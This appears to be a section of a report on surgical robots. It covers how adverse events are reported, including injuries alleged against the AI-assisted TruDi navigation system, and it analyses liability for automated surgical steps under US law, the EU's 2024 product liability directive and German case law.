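In the United States, adverse event reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it recurred. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file certain reports, while doctors and patients may file them voluntarily. A recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a device,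 shows that the device has a fault, but not how many people it hurt. Registries include patients who had no problems as well as those who did, so researchers can use them to calculate how often problems occur. Insurance records cover far more patients, but hospitals write them to get paid, and the records omit most of what happened in the operation.

### Why MAUDE cannot give a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

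*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, gives the number of reports but not the number of operations, the share of operations in which something reportable happens, or the share of those events that someone reports. A hundred reports from 10,000 operations could mean a 1% problem rate with complete reporting, or a 10% problem rate with one in ten problems reported. The number of reports is also an unreliable count of events, because several people may report the same event, and the FDA warns that reports can contain unverified information.

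The main study of MAUDE reports on surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), is now mostly of historical interest. It covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of operations from the manufacturer's publications and calculated about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, a rate that had stayed fairly steady since 2007.

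Rates calculated from MAUDE reports are best treated as lower bounds, because malfunctions appeared in MAUDE for 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own records had an average of 3%. Total reports per operation also rose sharply in 2013, after the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables and the press covered the safety of robotic surgery, so the increase may not mean that the robots were getting worse.

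About 10% of the reports concerned instruments that did not operate as intended, including some that moved without the surgeon's command. Such a movement is plainly a fault in teleoperation, but in supervised autonomy the robot is supposed to move by itself, so the person reporting the event would have to state the robot's instructions and how its movement differed from them.

The database's categories also do not separate automated robots from others. The label "orthopaedic stereotaxic equipment" can cover both an arm the surgeon guides and one that mills bone by itself. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports under that label from 2017 to 2021, and hardware failures made up 56% of the events.

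### AquaBeam after the trials

*Aquablation, Prostatic Urethral Lift, and Transurethral Water Vapor Therapy* (Kaplan-Marans et al., 2021) compared adverse event reports on AquaBeam from 2015 to 2020 with reports on two other prostate treatments, one using implants and the other steam. Of the 102 AquaBeam reports, 79 (78%) described severe or life-threatening events, as did 52% of the implant reports and 15% of the steam reports.

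This does not show that AquaBeam was five times as dangerous as steam, because the share of severe reports also depends on how many harmless error messages are reported. The share of reports that mention an event can also be much higher than the share of patients who have it. Transfusions appeared in 31% of the AquaBeam reports, but only 2.7% of patients needed one in *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure*, which followed about 180 men treated in ordinary practice.

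The reports are more useful for identifying types of harm. Four described a perforated rectum. UroToday's *Aquablation, Prostatic Urethral Lift, and Transurethral Water Vapor Therapy*, a commentary on the same study, attributes these injuries to the ultrasound probe, which the surgeon uses to plan and watch the cut. Equipment needed for supervision can therefore cause injury itself. One man in the all-comers study also had a perforated rectum, which suggests a rate of about 0.6%. With only one case, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 3%.

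Heidenberg, Nethery and colleagues (2024), in *Are adverse events during surgery for benign prostatic hyperplasia device related?*, examined 873 reports on prostate procedures. AquaBeam again had a higher share of clinically significant complications, but these were not associated with a reported malfunction. This fits the bleeding seen in trials, which can occur even when the waterjet works correctly. Counting malfunctions can also miss injuries caused by a bad plan. A robot that follows such a plan accurately has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and a hospital might attribute the injury to the risks of surgery.

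Hospital records can show what happens to patients whom the trials excluded. *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* describes a series by Ringler and colleagues of 174 men at one centre, some with prostates of 150 mL or more. The WATER trial excluded men with prostates larger than 80 mL. Within about two years, 12.9% of Ringler's patients needed another operation, and the rate was 24% among those with the largest prostates. In WATER, 5.2% had needed one by five years. The groups differ too much for a precise comparison, but WATER's figure is not a reliable guide for men with very large prostates.

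Chughtai, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *The role of manufacturer and user facility database in evaluating BPH*, reviewed 11 articles that used MAUDE to study benign prostatic hyperplasia (BPH). Nine had calculated "incidence" by dividing by the number of reports or failures instead of the number of patients treated. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that MAUDE is good for spotting unknown problems, but that researchers should study those problems using other sources before stating a rate.

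### Injuries linked to AI navigation

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head, and the surgeon moves the instrument. It is not a robot, but an automated robot would depend on the same kind of position information.

Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to its TruDi device. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so. After the change, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

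Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing in Texas. They allege that TruDi's AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One suit also alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order protects key records. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists one of the cases but does not independently confirm it, because the entry draws on Reuters and court filings.

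Reports came in roughly nine times as fast after the change. This increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish a cause. Surgeons using the system three times as often, and people being three times as likely to report a problem, would together produce the same increase.

One software fault is better documented. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that two builds of version 2.3.1 displayed the tip of a particular scraping instrument in the wrong place. The recall covered 141 systems, and the FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". Possible harms included leaking spinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull. The record does not mention AI or connect the fault with either lawsuit, both of which concern operations that used a balloon to widen the sinus. It does show that software can misplace an instrument on a surgeon's screen, and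 that an investigator needs to know the exact version in use.

TruDi is one of many AI devices named in adverse event reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may involve software errors that nobody recognised.

### Bile duct injuries in insurance records

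When the number of patients is known, large sets of records can reveal differences that an ordinary trial would be too small to detect. If a new technique doubled the rate of serious bile duct injury from 0.2% to 0.4%, a randomised trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

A 2026 analysis in *JAMA Surgery* covered 379,970 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who had their gallbladders removed between 2020 and 2023. Surgeons used a robot for 58,045 of them and ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) instruments for the rest. The robot's share of operations rose from 9.2% to 22.4% over that period. The risk of a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair was more than twice as high with the robot, according to Feedbagel's news summary, *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct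 Injury*. Surgeons teleoperated these robots, so the result is not evidence about automation.

Other studies disagree about whether the robot increases the risk:

| Study | Patients | Injury rate, robot | Injury rate, laparoscopic | Injuries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) | 1,026,088 on Medicare, 2010–2019 | 0.7% | 0.2% | Needing surgical repair within a year |
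| Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) | 737,908 on Medicare, 2010–2021 | 0.72% | 0.23% | Needing surgical repair within a year |
| Mayo Clinic, 2026 | 23,513 in one hospital system, 2014–2025 | 0.65% | 1.02% | Bile duct injuries, classified by type |
| Texas, 2026 | 32,740 inpatients, 2024 | 0.03% | 0.08% | Noticed before discharge |

Mullens and colleagues' rates come from the 40% of patients they set aside for testing. The Texas figures, from STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026), are based on only 20 injuries and exclude any that doctors found after the patient went home. A study of more than 844,000 acute operations in private insurance records found similar bile duct injury rates but more complications overall with the robot, according to OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite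 similar injury rates* (2025).

These patients were not randomly assigned to a technique, so the groups may have differed in ways that affect injuries. This confounding could bias the comparison in either direction. Surgeons may choose the robot for badly inflamed gallbladders, which would make it look more dangerous than it is, or practise with it on easy cases, which would make it look safer. If severe inflammation multiplied the risk of injury by five and affected 10% of laparoscopic patients, it would have to affect 45% of robotic patients to make their injury rate double the laparoscopic rate on its own. That seems a large gap, but several smaller differences could combine to have the same effect.

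In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata and colleagues used an instrumental variable to try to account for differences between patients. Such a variable influences which technique a patient gets but should not otherwise affect the outcome. They chose the share of gallbladder operations done with a robot in the patient's region the year before, because patients in regions with more robotic surgery are more likely to get it, whatever the state of their gallbladder. The relative risk fell from 3.16 to 1.88, which suggests that patient differences explained part of the excess risk but not all of it. The method assumes that regions that adopt robots quickly do not differ in other relevant ways, such as how their surgeons work.

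In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens and colleagues divided patients into three groups by predicted risk and found about three times as many injuries with the robot as with laparoscopy in each group. The ratios were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, with nearly identical confidence intervals, even though the low-risk group had fewer injuries. This suggests that their model applied one overall ratio to all three groups. If so, the result is weak evidence that the robot's effect is the same in easy and difficult operations.

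The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic team used information missing from insurance records to adjust for disease severity, the surgeon's case volume and the learning curve. In patients with acute inflammation, the adjusted odds of bile duct injury were 71% lower with the robot.

Surgeons' experience may explain much of the disagreement. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that surgeons would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match laparoscopic injury rates, and 87% of the surgeons in its Medicare data had done fewer than ten. A hospital introducing an automated robot would need results adjusted for the learning curve, which help to show how safe the robot is when experienced surgeons use it, as well as unadjusted results, which show what happened to patients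 while surgeons were learning.

Researchers would need more specific codes in insurance records to answer such questions about automation. If a bill said only that the surgeon had used a robot, they could not tell whether software or the surgeon had placed the clips.

### What an automated robot should record

Suppose that a robot trained to clip and cut the cystic duct cuts the main bile duct instead. The software may have misidentified the duct, the arm may have missed the planned point, or the surgeon may have approved a visibly wrong plan. The surgeon may even have taken over and made the cut by hand. To tell these apart, an investigator would need several records on one clock:

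| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Video, as the software received it | Whether the anatomy was visible |
| Commands, measured positions and forces, and electrosurgical current | Whether the robot did what its software ordered |
| Software version, settings and calibration | Whether other hospitals have the same fault |
| Each plan, the screen shown to the surgeon, and the time of approval | What the surgeon agreed to, and after how long |
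| Warnings, stops and takeovers | Who was in control, and how much time the surgeon had |

The timings would show whether the error was too fast for any surgeon to stop. If the robot moved towards the wrong duct for five seconds while a clear warning was active, a supervision error is much more likely, though the designers may still have made the warning easy to miss. The robot's clock and the video's clock have to agree closely, because at 50 mm per second a mismatch of a third of a second puts the instrument's logged position about 17 mm from where the video shows it.

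For a learned policy, the manufacturer should also keep the exact trained model and any random numbers it used. An investigator could then run the policy again on the recorded images, check that it gives the same command, and test whether it would have given a different one without smoke in the view. No log can fully show what the surgeon noticed, and even eye tracking would show only where the surgeon looked.

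Some of this recording already happens. STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026) describes an analysis of 234 recordings of robotic gallbladder dissection, in which motion data alone distinguished senior surgeons from trainees with a score of 0.97 out of 1. The data predicted patients' outcomes much less well, with a score of 0.72.

In 2016, Alemzadeh and colleagues called for better logging of incidents during robotic operations. The EU's AI Act requires logs that record events automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short if an investigator does not learn of a patient's injury until a year later. The Act does not list which events a surgical robot must log. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific. It requires cars to record when the system switches on or off, when it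 prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. A similar rule for surgical robots would also need to cover the surgical plan and its approval.

Routine logs could also supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks. If every robot recorded its automated stitches, warnings and takeovers, a manufacturer could calculate the rate of warnings and takeovers per thousand stitches and compare software versions. The logs would still miss injuries that appear later. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that AI systems track a robot's every movement but not complications after the operation. Hospitals would have to link the logs to patients' later records to find out which stitches leaked.

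## Who is liable when an automated step injures a patient

Suppose a robot rejoins a patient's bowel with an automated row of stitches while a surgeon supervises. Five days later the join leaks, and the patient needs a second operation. The patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital, the robot's manufacturer or all three. Robots that sew bowel by themselves are not yet in clinical use, so lawyers would have to argue from general rules and from cases about other devices.

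### Malpractice, hospital negligence and product liability

In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a competent surgeon and that this caused the injury. With an automated join, the surgeon's mistake could be choosing the robot for an unsuitable bowel, approving a bad plan, failing to stop the robot, or finishing the join badly by hand.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' mistakes. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as letting an untrained surgeon supervise the robot or ignoring a recall. This second kind of liability matters in the United States, where many surgeons are not hospital employees.

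In a product liability claim, the patient may allege that the particular robot departed from its design, that the design itself was unsafe, or that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings or instructions. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Any of these claims requires proof of cause, which is difficult because joins sewn by hand leak too. Suppose that 5% of hand-sewn joins leak, and 8% of those sewn by a robot with faulty software. Of every eight leaks with the faulty robot, five would have happened anyway, so the chance that the fault caused a given leak is

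(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁ = (8 − 5)/8 = 37.5%

where *r*₁ is the leak rate with the fault and *r*₀ the rate without it. American civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not. On these figures alone the patient would lose, and would keep losing until the fault more than doubled the leak rate. A recording that shows the leak starting at a stitch that missed the bowel wall would be much better evidence.

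### Four versions of the leak

**The surgeon approved a software-generated plan that left a wide gap between two stitches at a corner.** If a competent surgeon would have noticed the gap, the surgeon was probably negligent, and the manufacturer may also be liable for software that proposed the plan. But in the incision-line experiment, surgeons accepted 61% of the wrong suggestions. If most competent surgeons would have approved the same plan, the approval is hard to call negligent, and the patient has a better argument against the design of the software and its approval screen.

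The case against the surgeon is clearest when the surgeon fails to stop a visible error, for example when a suture thread cuts into the tissue for ten seconds while a warning is on the screen. The hospital may share the blame if it had asked the surgeon to watch two operating rooms at once. The manufacturer may also share it if the same warning had appeared so often without cause that surgeons had learned to dismiss it.

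Suppose the robot's needle caught only one of the two layers of bowel it was meant to join. It passed through in half a second, and the camera could not show the mistake beforehand. The surgeon had no time to stop the needle and cannot be negligent for failing to, but may still have been wrong to use the robot on this bowel. Surgeons often check a finished join by filling the bowel with air or dye, and one who skipped that check might also be liable for missing the leak. The main claim would be against the manufacturer, for selling a robot with no sensor to confirm that both layers were in place.

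A software update the week before had made the robot pull the thread tighter. If that caused the leak, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. The hospital could also be liable if the manufacturer had told it to retrain its surgeons and it did not. Its position would be much worse if it had put off installing an update that fixed a known fault. Companies may also dispute which of them is liable. Guzman and colleagues warn that responsibilities are unclear when one company makes the device and another develops its software.

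### Taylor and the duty to warn hospitals

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered a 2008 prostate removal with the da Vinci robot. The surgeon had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both with an experienced surgeon present. Fred Taylor's operation was the surgeon's first with the robot without that help.

Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had already had three operations there, and because of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him that way. During the operation Taylor's rectum tore. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later.

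The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot.

Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The majority replied that a doctor is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and a hospital, which needs the warnings to decide who may use the robot. This hospital had let surgeons operate alone after two supervised cases, while experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 cases to become confident with the robot. The judges compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. They also held that strict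 liability applied to the warnings.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital, but dissented because she thought a patient's family could not sue over a duty owed to someone else. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expected courts in other states not to follow it. Both wrote from the manufacturers' side, but the decision interprets a Washington statute and does not bind other states.

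This reasoning suits automated surgery well. A hospital has to know which kinds of bowel the robot handles badly, how often surgeons in tests miss its errors, and what each update changes. If the manufacturer told only the surgeons that an update had changed the thread tension, the hospital could not know its training was out of date.

The court also let the jury consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends the manufacturer's liability. That depends partly on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the negligence. Intuitive could argue that it did not expect a surgeon to disregard three specific warnings on one patient. A manufacturer would find it much harder to argue that nobody could foresee a supervising surgeon missing one bad stitch in fifty, because the FDA lists automation bias among the risks of autonomy.

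### How full approval can narrow a patient's claim

US federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that this bar covers ordinary negligence and strict liability claims as well as state regulations, because a successful claim holds the manufacturer to a duty under state law. The bar's effect on a claim depends on how the device reached the market.

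In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients sue over a device that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process. The FDA had found the device equivalent to an older one but had not formally reviewed the new device's safety, so federal law imposed no requirement specific to it that the lawsuit could contradict.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval (PMA). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had approved its design, labelling and manufacturing, and Medtronic needed the agency's permission for any change that affected safety. The court therefore barred the Riegels' claims that the design, labelling or manufacturing should have been different. The vote was eight to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.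 Riegel's doctor had used the catheter in a type of artery that the label excluded and inflated it beyond its rated pressure, so the claims might have failed anyway.

| What the patient alleges about the leak | Robot cleared by 510(k) | Robot with a PMA |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should have had a sensor to detect both layers of bowel | Claim can usually go ahead | Barred if the FDA approved the design without one |
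| The manual should have warned about swollen bowel | Claim can usually go ahead | Barred if the FDA approved the manual as written |
| The manufacturer changed the software without the permission it needed | Claim can usually go ahead | May survive, because the patient is relying on a federal requirement |
| The surgeon should have stopped the robot | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Lawyers call the claim in the third row a parallel claim, because the state duty matches the federal one. The court did not decide whether Riegel's lawsuit included one. For an automated robot, such a claim could depend on the predetermined change control plan. A patient would probably have no parallel claim if the manufacturer retrained the robot's policy within an FDA-approved plan, but might have one if the retraining went beyond the plan.

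The distinction has affected few devices so far. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and approved 32 through PMA, and most surgical robots have also used 510(k). But if the agency starts to require PMA for automated surgery, patients will lose some of their claims. They would be worst off if nobody had time to stop the needle, because the surgeon would have done nothing wrong, the patient could not sue over the missing sensor, and there might be no one else to pay.

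It is less clear whether federal law displaces state claims over De Novo devices, because a manufacturer could argue that their special controls are specific federal requirements of the kind that do so. For example, AquaBeam's controls require training in how to stop the jet, so its manufacturer might say that a patient cannot sue it for not providing more demanding training. The patient could answer that special controls are a minimum and that the FDA never approved the device's design in the detail that a PMA involves.

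None of this is a good reason to avoid PMA, since a trial that reveals a fault before sale is better for patients than a lawsuit afterwards. But if Congress or the FDA requires PMA for automated surgery, Congress should also decide how to compensate people injured by an approved design.

### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A robot that entered service earlier stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone years later.

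Software now counts as a product, whether it is part of the robot or sold separately. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective.

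A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose
- the patient shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
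- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.

A leak alone would probably not count as an obvious malfunction, because well-sewn joins can leak too, but a robot stitching the bowel to the bladder would count as one.

In technically complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity, and a surgical robot with a learned policy involves both. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

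Disclosure helps a patient only if the evidence still exists. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months at a minimum. If the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the log by the time the patient asks for it, a court may have no reason to presume a defect. Hospitals should keep the records of every automated operation for at least as long as patients can sue.

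Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The recitals make an exception if the owner does not install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied, which could leave the patient with a claim only against the hospital.

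The rule on other people's mistakes matters even more for supervised autonomy. If a defective robot and an inattentive surgeon together caused the leak, a court cannot reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient because the surgeon was also at fault. The manufacturer would have to pay in full and could then try to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital under national law. In Washington, by contrast, a jury could decide that the surgeon's negligence ended the manufacturer's liability.

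Manufacturers keep one important defence: they are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer of a learned policy might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular error. That argument should fail if testing on swollen bowel would have revealed the error, even if the company never did that testing.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed, according to a press release from that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).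 A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so Austrian patients may have to rely on the old rules until parliament passes a new law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new directive does not cover claims against a surgeon who supervised badly or a hospital that trained its staff poorly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to bring. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

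The withdrawal is still controversial. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal had left. The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it regulates how companies and hospitals handle AI but does not give an injured patient a claim for damages.

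For now, claims against surgeons and hospitals depend on national law. In Germany, a court presumes that the hospital made a mistake if the injury came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, and judges have applied this presumption to faulty equipment. It is debatable whether a hospital fully controls a robot's policy that an outside company trained and can update.

### The German ROBODOC case and informed consent

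In September 1995 a surgeon at a German clinic used ROBODOC to fit a woman's artificial hip. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant was in exactly the right position, but the operation damaged a nerve, and she lost some use of her leg and foot. She sued the clinic's operator, its medical director and the surgeon. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, rejected her final appeal in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006).

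The judges accepted that using ROBODOC was not a mistake in itself. Doctors may use a new method if its expected benefits and its known or suspected drawbacks, responsibly compared with those of standard treatment, justify it. The woman also had not proved an error during the operation. An expert testified that surgeons cannot always avoid overstretching the nerve when they fit the hip socket. ROBODOC milled the thigh bone, not the socket, so it may not have contributed to the injury.

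She came closer to winning on informed consent. Her doctors had told her that the method was new but not that it might carry unknown risks, and the judges held that they should have. A patient must be able to choose between a familiar operation with known risks and a new one whose dangers nobody fully understands yet.

She still lost, because the doctors had warned her about nerve damage when they explained the conventional operation, and she had accepted the risk that later occurred. The judges did not decide whether the doctors should also have told her that a longer operation might make nerve damage more likely. Doctors need not mention mere conjecture, even about a new method, but they may have to mention a suspicion once it becomes concrete enough. The study that found more nerve injuries with ROBODOC did not appear until 2003.

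This ruling gives patients a strong right to information but a weak remedy. Before almost any bowel operation, the surgeon warns the patient that the join may leak. If an automated join leaked, a German patient who had not been told about the robot's unknown risks could lose for the same reason as the woman with the damaged nerve. The missing warning would matter more if the robot caused an injury the surgeon had not mentioned, such as a stitch through a neighbouring organ.

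A hospital could not skip the warning just because the robot had a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) explains that certification shows only that a device may be sold, not that treatment with it is standard. In *VI ZR 105/18* (2019), the Bundesgerichtshof again considered what patients must be told about treatment outside the accepted standard.

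For an automated join, the surgeon should tell the patient which part the robot will sew, how many people it has treated, and how often surgeons have had to take over. The patient should also know that ordinary suturing or stapling is available. But a patient cannot judge whether eight successful tests are enough. Buchner (2006), in *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, asked whether disclosure or control in advance better protects patients from new methods. ROBODOC is a good argument for control in advance, because in 1995 even the doctors had no reliable comparison to disclose.

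### Who should answer for the automated step?

The simplest proposal is to keep the surgeon responsible for everything. Lee and colleagues note that the surgeon already bears this responsibility with current robots at levels 2 and 3, reviewing and deciding what the robot will do. They think this may be adequate for those robots but not for more autonomous ones. Under this proposal, the patient knows whom to sue, and surgeons have a reason to refuse a robot they do not trust. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) also expects surgeons to go on leading operations, but raises the concern that decisions made by AI could create confusion about who is in charge. Surgeons also cannot inspect or repair the software, so making them pay for its faults does little to remove those faults.

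Another option is to hold the manufacturer liable for whatever the robot does during the automated step. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how it drives, and the company behind the system is responsible for its behaviour. The analogy is imperfect because that person does not have to watch the road, whereas the surgeon is there to watch the robot. The surgeon also prepares the tissue, so a stitch may fail because the two ends of bowel were under too much tension before the robot started.

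Under shared liability, the patient could recover the full amount from any party at fault, and the parties would then divide the cost among themselves. A hospital and a manufacturer could agree in advance how to divide it, for instance by using the robot's log to establish who was in control. This works well for patients as long as the agreement cannot limit their rights, and the European directive already forbids such limits for product claims.

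No-fault schemes pay injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was negligent. New Zealand and Sweden have such schemes for injuries from medical treatment. They avoid the argument about whether the surgeon should have reacted faster, but they still need rules for which injuries qualify. If a scheme paid €50,000 for every leak and 5% of joins leaked, it would need €2,500 per operation. Paying only for leaks that the robot caused would be cheaper, but patients would again have to prove the cause. Manufacturers would also have less reason to improve their robots unless those with worse records paid more into the scheme.

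The best arrangement for supervised autonomy would probably require the manufacturer to compensate the patient first when an automated step goes wrong. The manufacturer could then recover money from the surgeon or hospital if it showed that a competent supervisor had enough information and time to prevent the injury. This puts the burden of proof on the company that has the software and its test data, but a surgeon who ignored a clear warning would still be liable.

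### Blame for errors that no one could have stopped

Rivero-Moreno and colleagues raise the concern that surgeons may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a robot's error as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. A surgeon with a stop button is a supervisor in name only if the robot makes an error in a tenth of a second, which is too fast for the surgeon to react.

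In legal theory, the surgeon is fairly safe, because negligence means failing to do what a competent person would have done, and no competent person could have stopped that error. The objection is stronger in practice, because the patient has met the surgeon but not the engineers, and the evidence that would clear the surgeon may be on the manufacturer's computers. A surgeon may also settle to avoid a trial, as the one in *Taylor* did. If the robot had premarket approval (PMA), the patient might be unable to sue over its design and so have a strong reason to look for a mistake by the surgeon.

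In *Taylor*, an expert witness for the manufacturer, Intuitive, told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent. A manufacturer of automated robots would have the same incentive to blame the supervising surgeon. *Taylor* is not an example of unfair blame, however, because that surgeon controlled every movement and had disregarded Intuitive's advice.

Reaction times could provide a fairer test. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer would measure how long surgeons take to notice and stop each kind of fault, and publish the time within which 95% of them do so. Suppose this is three seconds for a tightening thread. If the log showed that the fault was visible for only one second before the tissue tore, the court would presume that the surgeon was not at fault. If it was visible for ten seconds, the surgeon would have to explain why they did not stop it. The test would need to use ordinary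 surgeons facing unannounced faults, because testing alert experts would make the limit unfairly short.

### What surveys have found

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues asked 2,191 people in 78 countries whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible for a patient's injury in each of five hypothetical cases. Respondents blamed the surgeon less as the robot took over more of the decisions. But some still blamed the surgeon when the surgeon had played no part in the decision, and there was no consensus about who was responsible for a fully autonomous robot. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues cite more than 10,900 responses to the survey, which is the number of answers, not people.

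Respondents had to choose the party most responsible, so the survey did not measure how many would have divided the blame. The result still matters in countries where juries decide these cases. If some jurors blame a surgeon who made no decision, the judge's instructions about what the surgeon could have done become very important.

*Robotic surgery*, an online survey of 216 adults in Britain, found that people aged 25 to 64 held doctors accountable for errors more than those aged 18 to 24 did, as did people without a university education compared with graduates. Respondents who worked in medicine blamed manufacturers more than other respondents did, which may reflect better knowledge of the technology or sympathy with colleagues. This group could have included people with no clinical role, such as hospital administrators, because the question asked about working "in the medical field".

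The survey paper suggests that limited knowledge and negative media coverage may affect whether people accept robotic surgery. But most robots in hospitals today are teleoperated, so someone comfortable with "robotic surgery" may not accept a robot that sews by itself. A more useful survey would describe the leaking join, state what the surgeon could see and how many seconds they had to react, and vary those facts between respondents.

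### Would the robot be practising medicine?

Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 might count as practising medicine, because they would make decisions independently. The FDA regulates devices but not medical practice, so Lee and colleagues want medical societies to help work out how to evaluate such robots. In the United States, however, state medical boards license doctors, and the societies have no power to do so.

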